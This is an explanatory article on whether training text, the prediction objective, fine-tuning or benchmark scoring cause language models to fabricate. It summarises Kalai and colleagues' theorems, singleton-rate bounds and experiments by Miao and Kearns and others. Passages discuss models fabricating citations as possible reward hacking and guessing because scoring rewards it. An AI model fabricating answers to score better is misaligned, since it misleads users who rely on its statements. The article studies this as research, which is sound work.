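# Do training data and objectives cause language models to fabricate?

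## What does it mean to say that training data reward fabrication?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes false. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three of them "What does PGGB stand for?" and reported the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which doesn't match the letters, and added that this was a closed-end fund trading on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of the three asked for context or admitted to not knowing. PGGB does have at least one real meaning. It is the PanGenome Graph Builder, a genomics program that Garrison,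 Guarracino and colleagues described in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024).

Language models sometimes invent an answer when they could say "I don't know". One explanation is that training and testing favour a plausible answer over an admission of ignorance. A rival explanation is that models lack the ability to know, represent or check the facts. People often shorten the first explanation to "training data reward fabrication", but this phrase combines several different claims, some of which are not about data. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of how developers make a language model.

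### From next-word prediction to a chatbot

Developers train a language model on large amounts of data instead of writing its answers into it. During training, the model learns its own strategies for solving problems, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that it predicts each next word better from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Multiplying the predictions together gives the probability of a whole passage:

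$$\hat{p}(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i \hat{p}(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Training lowers the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$ over the passages $x in the training text. This average, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the model assigns high probability to those passages. It has no term for whether a passage is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of the same research, notes that pretraining text provides only examples of fluent language, without "true" or "false" labels.

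A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It is trained to continue text, not to answer questions, so developers put it through post-training. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on a smaller set of example prompts with written answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. The second model's score is called the reward, and the developer adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly.

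Developers also evaluate models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. Running a benchmark doesn't change a model's parameters, but developers use the results to choose among data, methods and finished models, so the scoring rule affects which models reach the public.

### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover false statements about the world in general.

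An answer can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who studies general question answering would not, because it is true. Huang and colleagues call the first kind of failure faithfulness hallucination, where the output departs from the instruction or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. They call the second factuality hallucination, where the output conflicts with facts about the world or nobody can verify it.

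A hallucination, in the broad sense, is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it was given. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific detail, such as a date, a name or a citation, for which the model has no basis. Huang and colleagues give the example of a response that attributes the extinction of the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed, to the construction of the Eiffel Tower. The three readings of PGGB are also fabrications. Crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the light bulb is a hallucination but not a fabrication, because the model is repeating a popular error that may appear many times in its training text.

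Researchers disagree about how to classify that last case. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measures hallucination against the training data and the prompt, and treats factuality as a separate problem. On its definition, a model whose data end in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, even after the 2024 Games in Paris. Nor does a model that repeats an error from its training text. Under this definition, false statements in the data cannot cause hallucination by being copied, so part of the question about data is settled without an experiment, whereas the wider definition leaves that part open.

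### Incentives without intentions

An incentive to fabricate, as meant here, is any property of the data, the objective or the scoring under which a model that fabricates does better than one that abstains (declines to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know"). Data have no aims, and a model doesn't need any for such an incentive to affect it.

Suppose an obituary in the training text gives a birthday that nothing earlier in the text helps to predict. One model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, so it gives the true date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of about 5.9 (using natural logarithms). Another puts 99% of its probability on the words "an unknown date" and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the calendar, for a loss of about 10.5. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the first. But if the first model is asked to complete the sentence, it will give a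 specific date, which will be wrong 364 times in 365. If the obituary had left out the birthday, the comparison would have gone the other way, so even here it is hard to separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the text's content.

Benchmark scores can encourage fabrication more indirectly. OpenAI states that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations"; they influence developers, who build and release models that guess because those models score higher. This is selection, somewhat like breeding. It becomes direct training pressure only if the developer also uses that kind of score as the reward.

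Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* gives a popular version of the argument, which is that training doesn't punish wrong guesses, so the rational strategy is always to guess, even if that only raises the chance of being right from 0 to 0.001%. This fits a test that counts only right answers. It fits pretraining less well, because the pretraining loss penalizes probability put on the wrong words, although it penalizes abstaining more than guessing whenever the text contains an answer. The word "strategy" should not imply that the model plans to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tests the hypothesis that models fabricate citations because training has rewarded it, and concludes "possibly, but not proven". It explicitly makes no claim that models deceive strategically.

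### Four claims in one phrase

With these distinctions in hand, the phrase "training data reward fabrication" breaks up into four claims.

1. The text is at fault. It contains errors, which the model learns to repeat, and few admissions of ignorance, so the model has little to imitate when it lacks an answer. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, gave the name "imitative falsehood" to a false answer that is highly probable given the training text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis.
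2. The prediction objective is at fault, and would produce falsehoods even from text with no errors in it. Kalai and colleagues argue this with a set of theorems. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, whereas nothing about a person predicts their birthday.
3. The fine-tuning examples are at fault. If an annotator writes a correct answer to a question that the model could not have answered, the model may learn the fact. It may also learn to produce an answer of that shape whether or not it has one. Huang and colleagues add that conventional fine-tuning makes the model complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty.
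4. The rewards and test scores are at fault. Most benchmarks give an abstention the same zero as an error, so a guess can only help. And a person ranking two responses may prefer the one with more citations without checking whether they exist. As Naboulsi points out, an invented reference looks exactly as well supported as a real one to anybody who does not look it up.

Only the claims about the text and the fine-tuning examples concern what the data contain. The other two concern what developers do with the data or how they grade the result. The distinction matters because a company that blamed its text would spend money on cleaning it, and much of that money would be wasted if the objective were the cause.

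The claim about the text also has two parts. Errors in the text explain why a model repeats a well-known misconception, but not why it invents something like "Perfect Guard Group Buy", which is hardly a common belief about PGGB. The part relevant to such inventions is the shortage of text in which someone faces a question and says they cannot answer it.

### The ability explanation, and how to tell the causes apart

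According to the ability explanation, models fabricate because they cannot store, retrieve, represent or check the facts. This is uncontroversial in some cases. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812. The correct product is 152,643, and we can explain the error without any incentive to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also accept that some errors come from poor models, such as when systems that process text as tokens miscount letters.

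In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make a much stronger claim. They argue that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, represents associations among tokens and not the world, so it cannot detect when it lacks the facts. In their view, better incentives would change the style of the output but would not remove the cause of fabrication. Even "I don't know" would be just another learned sequence of words, which the model produces when the context resembles those in which it saw the phrase. They propose a checker outside the model that can block an answer.

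Each explanation implies something different about which changes ought to work.

| Where the cause lies | What should reduce fabrication | What should fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data | Correcting errors, adding admissions of ignorance, removing fine-tuning answers for which the model has no basis | Nothing more should be necessary: better data should be a cure |
| Objective or scoring | Changing what training and tests reward, even with the same facts in the data | Clean data alone |
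| Ability | Adding the missing facts, or a check on them from outside | Changed incentives, which should produce silence but no added knowledge |

The prediction about ability needs care, because abstaining never teaches a model anything, whatever the cause of its errors. Bang and colleagues observe that it prevents made-up content without improving the model's knowledge of facts. A model that abstains more but knows no more is therefore consistent with both explanations. The questions it abstains on are better evidence. If it would have got most of them wrong, then it had some usable signal of its own ignorance, and the old incentives were keeping that signal out of its answers. If it abstains almost at random, losing right answers as fast as wrong ones, Ackermann and Emanuilov's explanation is better supported.

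Lin and colleagues proposed another test in 2021, which compares models of different sizes. A larger model learns its training text more closely, so errors that come from learning the text badly, like the multiplication, should become rarer with size, while imitative falsehoods should become more common. On their 817 questions, the largest models were generally the least truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. However, Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke imitative falsehoods and discarded some that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which biases the comparison against large models to some degree. They ran further experiments to address this. The models are also now very old, and the test concerns popular misconceptions more than invented details.

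A cleaner approach is to hold ability fixed and vary the incentive. Naboulsi reasons that if inability were the only cause, the rate of invented citations should depend only on how hard it is to produce a genuine one. If changing the prompt or the reward then changed this rate while the model's knowledge stayed the same, that would be evidence against inability as the only cause, though it could still be one of the causes.

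The causes can easily combine in a single answer. In the birthday example, the model may lack the date because it was missing from the training text, or appeared only once and left no usable trace. Pretraining has still trained the model to produce a date there, and fine-tuning has trained it to answer questions directly. A benchmark then gives it a 1-in-365 chance of a point for guessing and no chance for abstaining. Removing any one of these causes might reduce fabrication without eliminating it. The PGGB question can't separate them either, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the genomics program was in the three models' training text. An experiment might be able to measure how much each cause contributes, and for which kinds of question.

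### Changing the data, correcting the output, supplying documents

Remedies also need to be distinguished by whether they change the data or the scoring. A data intervention changes what a model trains on to reduce hallucination, for example by filtering false statements out of the pretraining text or adding fine-tuning examples in which the right response is "I don't know". Changing the reward while keeping the same examples is a change to the scoring.

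Output correction checks, revises or withholds a response after the model has generated it, without changing the trained model. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple form in which the model answers the same question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. The outside checker that Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend is also output correction, but it consults a structured store of facts instead of a second answer from the model.

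Retrieval is a third kind of remedy. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. This changes the information available to the model as it writes, without changing the training data or correcting a finished response. Retrieval can therefore supply knowledge that abstention cannot, but it also creates new opportunities to be unfaithful to a source. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country with no capital, and answers that the capital is Freedstadt.

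Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found fabrication rates of 17 to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which query a database of cases before they answer. If missing facts were the only cause of fabrication, giving a model the right documents should end it. The study is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the ability explanation, but limited evidence, because the tools may have failed to find the right case in the database.

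## Does learning to predict text produce falsehoods even from true text?

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which learns to predict its training text well will still produce falsehoods about some kinds of fact, even if that text contains no false statements.

Any proof that learning to predict text produces falsehoods, even from true text, must account for models that never state one. The September 2025 preprint from OpenAI and Georgia Tech mentions a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, and another that recites a training text chosen at random. Neither is useful for predicting new text. The proof shows that when a fact follows no pattern and does not appear in the training text, a model can avoid errors about it only by being a bad predictor, in a mathematically precise sense.

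### Using a language model as a judge

The argument compares producing true texts with recognizing them. Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce, a finite set $\mathcal{X}$, and divide them into valid texts $\mathcal{V}$ and errors $\mathcal{E}$. When the subject is hallucination, an error is a plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ that never produces an error. The model is another distribution, $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is the probability that a text drawn from it is an error:

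$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

In the recognition task, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid", a classifier must label a text as valid or as an error. The text has an equal chance of being drawn from the training distribution or picked uniformly at random from the possible errors. Any language model can do this task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text "valid" if that probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. The misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is how often these labels are wrong.

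Theorem 1 is that for any model and any error-free training distribution,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The main term is twice the misclassification rate. If the model's probabilities don't separate true texts from false ones, the model will produce falsehoods. The other terms weaken this conclusion. The ratio of valid texts to errors, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The term $\delta = |\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})|$ measures miscalibration, where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of high-confidence texts, those to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. It is the gap between how often the model produces these texts and how often they appear in the training distribution.

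Suppose the only question is when one person was born, and the model has no information about the date, so it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls just below it. The classifier therefore labels every date an error, including the true one. It is right when the coin lands tails and wrong when it lands heads, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No text is high-confidence, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem then implies an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 0.99725. The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.99726.

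Models that never err also satisfy the theorem, because their $\delta$ is large. Suppose "I don't know" counts as a valid response, but the training text always gives the date. A model that always answers "I don't know" gives the true date no probability, so its classifier still rejects the true date and the main term is still 1. But $\delta$ is also 1, because the model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in the training distribution, and the bound drops below zero.

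The reciting model works out in the same way. Suppose that 20% of what the training distribution produces is missing from the particular sample the model trained on. Its classifier rejects all of this, which makes the main term 0.2. It also produces texts from the sample 100% of the time, when they should make up 80%, so $\delta$ is 0.2 and cancels the main term. (This assumes that there are more possible errors than training texts, so that everything the model recites clears the threshold.)

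### The proof in outline

The proof splits the texts at the threshold. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are accepting falsehoods. The model produces each accepted falsehood with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while the recognition task presents it with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$. Each one therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

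Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are true texts that it rejects. These make up a share $p(\mathcal{B})$ of the training distribution, and the recognition task draws from that distribution half the time, so they contribute $p(\mathcal{B})/2$ to the misclassification rate. The model must also put a total probability within $\delta$ of $p(\mathcal{B})$ on texts below the threshold. True texts can account for little of this probability, because there are at most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them below the threshold, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, for a total of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest goes to falsehoods. Adding the cases above and below the threshold gives Theorem 1.

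Theorem 2 extends this to questions. Each example is now a prompt $c$ with a response $r$, and each prompt has its own sets of valid responses $\mathcal{V}_c$ and errors $\mathcal{E}_c$:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c|\mathcal{V}_c|}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \delta$$

The proof does not depend on the model writing one word at a time. Any distribution over whole texts is also a distribution over next words, so the order of writing makes no statistical difference, ignoring limits on computation. The preprint from OpenAI attributes the errors to fitting the distribution of language at all, rather than to word-by-word writing, in which a model that has produced "was born on" has to continue with some date.

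### Why prediction training keeps miscalibration small

The theorem would be of little interest if pretraining left $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that it doesn't. Take a trained model, multiply the probability of every high-confidence text by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The cross-entropy loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - p(\mathcal{T})\log s + \log\big(s\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) + 1 - \hat{p}(\mathcal{T})\big)$$

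The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(\mathcal{T}) - p(\mathcal{T})$, and $\delta$ is the size of that slope. If a model puts 70% of its probability on high-confidence texts, but they make up only 60% of the training distribution, then the slope is 0.1 and lowering $s$ slightly would lower the loss. If a model is at a minimum of the loss, no small change in $s$ can lower the loss, so $\delta$ is 0. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, which seems safe for a large neural network.

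A model can be calibrated in this sense ($\delta = 0$) without having learned anything, for example by spreading its probability evenly over all plausible texts. Some evidence suggests that real models are calibrated after pretraining. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the pretrained version's probabilities closely matched its success rate, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reprint these results but caution that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from calibration on freely written statements, which the theory requires.

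A well-calibrated forecast produces a falsehood only when a developer draws one outcome from it and presents that outcome as an answer. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a made-up sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model composes whole sentences like this one at random, nearly all of them will be false.

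### Counting the facts that appear once

How often a calibrated model errs on patternless facts depends on how many of them its training text left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The method estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new as the fraction of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once. This works because an item set aside from the sample is new relative to the rest only if it has no duplicate there.

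Kalai and Vempala applied this "missing mass" estimate to language models. In their setting each document contains at most one fact, all the documents are true and there are no prompts. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement likelier than another. They then prove that, with 99% probability,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

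where $n$ is the number of documents and the monofact rate is the fraction of them whose fact appears only once. If half of all posts about who ate what and where were one-offs, a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements on the subject.

Theorem 3, from the later work by Kalai and colleagues, adds prompts and abstentions. Each prompt $c$ has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of candidates and independently of all the others. In the training text, writers give that answer with probability $\alpha_c$ and otherwise abstain, and an abstention always counts as valid. A singleton is a prompt that somebody answers exactly once in the $N$ training examples, ignoring abstentions, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by $N$. Then, again with 99% probability,

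$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues treats answers missing from the training text as if they were drawn after training, which is valid because training can't depend on them. The classifier's labels are already fixed by then, so on prompts with missing answers it is wrong half the time on average, whatever labels it chose. Twice its misclassification rate is therefore at least about the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. Theorem 2 converts this into a bound on the error rate.

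The errors that the theorem predicts fall on questions whose answers don't appear in the training text. The number of singletons only indicates how many such questions there are, so a model could memorize every singleton and still obey the bound.

### Birthdays in numbers

In the preprint's test on 11 May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. This is roughly what one would expect from a model drawing from a spread of dates, though the theorem covers only calibrated models, and DeepSeek-V3, as a released model, may not be calibrated.

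Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.2. This rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If ten examples give Einstein's birthday eight times and two strangers' birthdays once each, the rate is 2/10, even though two of the three people appear only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the term $2/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is about 0.005. The remaining correction depends on the amount of data.

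| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lower bound, before subtracting miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | None (below zero) |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 10,000 examples the bound is useless, because the correction is more than four times the singleton rate. With 100 million examples the bound is about 0.18 minus miscalibration, which is close to the rule of thumb Kalai and colleagues use to predict hallucination on at least 20% of birthdays. No proof could raise the bound much, because the second half of Theorem 3 describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate, with the same 100 million examples, is at most about 0.201.

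However, the 20% is hypothetical. For country capitals, which training text repeats constantly, the singleton rate would be near zero and the bound would be uninformative. This fits the fact that models rarely get capitals wrong.

### Why cleaning the text and adding "I don't know" is not enough

Neither removing errors from the training text nor adding admissions of ignorance avoids the bound in Theorem 3, because the theorem already assumes text with no errors and allows for any number of abstentions.

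The calibrated model in the second half of the theorem shows why. It reproduces every answer in its training text. When a question was never answered there, the model abstains with probability $1 - \alpha_c$, as often as writers do, and otherwise picks a candidate at random. If writers decline half of all birthday questions, the model declines half of the unseen ones and makes up a date for the rest. A writer who gives a date has usually looked it up or known the person. The model has learned how often writers answer, but writers abstain when they don't know the answer, and the facts they don't know differ from the ones the model is missing.

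Adding abstentions to the training data can lower a model's overall error rate without making the answers it gives more reliable. If 100 million birthday examples include 20 million singletons, adding another 100 million examples in which somebody declines to answer lowers the singleton rate from 0.2 to 0.1. The error rate over all responses falls by roughly the same amount. But the model now gives a date only half as often, so about a fifth of the dates it does give are still wrong.

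The theorem doesn't rule out abstentions that match the gaps in the model's knowledge. If writers had declined every question that the text would otherwise have answered only once, there would be no singletons and the bound would vanish. Ordinary writers have no reason to do this, but a developer could test what a model knows and write examples of declining the questions it can't answer. This is the idea behind training on abstentions to reduce fabrication.

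### An experimental test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training models on data in which they controlled the singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once. They drew the number of times each fact appeared from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts appeared very often and most appeared rarely. Changing the distribution's shape changed the singleton rate.

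Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each trained model then generated 10,000 records, and any record not in the full set of true ones counted as a hallucination. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

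A calibrated model with a singleton rate of 100% should hallucinate nearly all the time. These models reached only 50%, but they were not calibrated. Their miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns say they used the inequality as a guide and did not strictly check it, because the exact coefficients varied between models and datasets. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship more than its size.

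The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause of the hallucinations. After writing a director's name, a bigram model picks a genre without regard to the film, so it splices records together. These errors come from the model's weakness as well as from missing facts. Because the number of examples stayed at 10,000, a lower singleton rate also meant fewer distinct facts to learn, which would make the task easier under almost any theory.

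Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers (two versions each of T5 and GPT-2) on invented biographies containing a name, birth date, hometown and four other details. They varied the singleton rate from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons. Because the models were already pretrained, the experiment tests the theory's logic on new facts, not pretraining itself.

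Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose, by repeating some randomly chosen training examples so that the models became overconfident about them. If hallucination is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, a more miscalibrated model should have room to hallucinate less. In the bigram models, repeating 312 of the 5,000 examples halved hallucination in some cases. Repeating all 5,000 had no effect, because it left their relative frequencies unchanged.

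T5-Small was trained normally for two-thirds of the run on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and then 5% of the examples were repeated ten times. Hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy in completing prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed roughly the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly and hallucination remained high, as one would expect if the training loss favours good prediction over avoiding falsehoods.

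In GPT-2, however, the same late repetition made hallucination worse. Repeating examples at the start of training reduced it by 8 to 10%, and repeating them at both points had little or no effect. GPT-2 has the same decoder-only design as most current chatbots, so these more modest figures are probably a better guide to how chatbots would respond, though all four models are tiny by today's standards. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may output the repeated facts where they don't belong. The paper, published in *PNAS* in February 2026, lists its reviewers as "A.K." of OpenAI and "S.S.V." of Georgia Tech, evidently Kalai and Vempala.

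The GPT-2 result shows that miscalibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain why, using the framework of Kalai and Vempala. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements not in its training data. In that framework, unseen falsehoods vastly outnumber unseen truths, and the training data can't be used to tell them apart, so any model that produces new statements will almost certainly hallucinate some of the time, whether or not it is calibrated. Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate whenever the missing mass is large. On this account, repeating examples helps only if it moves probability back onto statements in the training data. They also prove that more training data alone can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model continues to innovate.

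### How far the assumptions reach

These results are about arbitrary facts, and few facts are completely arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala allow for some regularity, and note that if enough people ate the same lunch every day, a model could learn their habits and hallucinate less. The argument does not apply to sums and other facts that follow rules, so it gives no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

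Invented citations are among the best-known fabrications, but Theorem 3 gives no reason to expect many of them. Publishers and authors advertise their work, so most real references appear many times online, in catalogues, CVs and other papers. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues accept this and suggest that models may invent references because they represent the facts poorly, which is an explanation based on ability.

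Theorem 3 also assumes that each prompt has one correct answer, with one way of writing it. This simplification is fairly harmless, since more ways of stating a fact would probably mean more errors. The number of wrong answers matters much more. A yes-or-no question has only one, so the term $2/\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|$ equals 2 and makes the bound trivial. The formula uses the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, so a single yes-or-no question among millions would have the same effect. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice. In a long response such as a biography, one falsehood makes the whole text an error, so one wrong date counts the same as an entirely invented life.

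Assuming that the training text has no errors strengthens the argument, which is meant to show that falsehoods arise even then. Kalai and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains, but they expect a mismatch to raise the error rate. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about the idealized setting in general. They note that real documents each contain many facts, which might make hallucination rarer than their bound implies.

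A less obvious limit is that the error rate refers to responses drawn at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Suppose writers decline 5% of birthday questions. A calibrated model asked for an unseen birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each date about 0.26%. If the developer always took the most probable response, the model would answer "I don't know" and never make up a birthday. If the developer instead took the most probable word at each step, with the month first, the model would give a date, because a 31-day month has a probability of about 8%, which is higher than 5%. Either rule makes the output very different from the calibrated distribution, so $\delta$ is large and the theorem no longer guarantees much.

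The same applies to post-training. Chatbots are not base models, and the OpenAI preprint states that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. It notes that anybody could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and having the system respond "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk on the preprint, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. With a singleton rate of 0.2, the bound vanishes for any $\delta$ above 0.2.

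So the theorems give a reason to expect fabrication in a model fresh from pretraining, but we can't use them to determine how much of a released chatbot's fabrication is left over from that stage. Measuring $\delta$ for a released model would at least show whether the bound still applies to it. Kalai and colleagues describe how an auditor could do this by comparing how often training texts and the model's own outputs exceed the probability threshold. The auditor would need a sample of the training text, which most companies don't publish.

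## Do errors and omissions in the training text teach fabrication?

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues imply that a model would invent birthdays even if its training text contained no errors. But real training text repeats popular myths and contains answers that go beyond what their sources support. It may also contain too few examples of people admitting that they don't know. Any of these flaws could make fabrication worse.

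### Popular misconceptions

Lin and colleagues asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's answer was only "You smash a mirror," while the largest model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. The largest model had presumably learned better what people tend to write about broken mirrors.

The best model in TruthfulQA, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging it to be truthful, avoided falsehoods on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. However, the scoring counts "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks as truthful, so a small model can do well by saying little. Larger models gave more informative answers, which could explain some of their extra falsehoods. A multiple-choice version removes the advantage of saying little by comparing the probabilities a model gives to fixed true and false answers.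 The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J still scored 12% lower than a model with 125 million parameters, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

Filtering the questions against the largest GPT-3 could also have made the test unfair to large models, but the decline with size appeared even in the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used in the filtering. To check whether odd phrasing caused the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia of the same form. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. These results are good evidence that the models learned the myths from text, although they are based on the models' answers, not on a count of the myths in the training data.

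The decline with size applies to models that only learn to predict text. Lin and colleagues also report results for slightly later models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which could also search the web. These models did better, but still much worse than the person.

Text can mislead a model without containing a false statement. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. In one question, the model must choose whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may pick Einstein because text about relativity often mentions him. Across 2,925 questions, recent GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models picked the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time when asked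 for only a name. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often names and facts appear together in the training text. If they are right, removing false statements would not prevent these errors, because the sentences linking Einstein to relativity are true.

### Experiments that vary the false text

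Researchers can test the effect of false text more directly by writing the training data themselves. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give equal probability to correct and false solutions.

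The result depended on the kind of error. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, measured against every false solution the error generator could have produced. When one false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, the correct solution got about 49%, so the model did not favor it. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

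When solutions following the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. At 80 to 20, it did so in 90%. Random errors were much less harmful. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model assigned the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have assigned by copying the frequencies.

A likely reason is that a model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as a true one, whereas nothing in the problem predicts a random error. This can't be the whole explanation, because models still favoured correct answers over one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov also withdrew an earlier, stronger claim, that models favour whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, after further controls failed to support it. These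 are small models trained on formal maths, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Still, the contrast suggests why myths are so persistent, since everyone who repeats the superstition about broken mirrors gives the same seven years, while careless mistakes vary from person to person.

Exposure to a fact in training text doesn't fully determine what a model learns about it. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular facts. These changes had a consistent overall effect on whether models learned the facts, but adding documents didn't guarantee learning and removing them didn't always prevent it.

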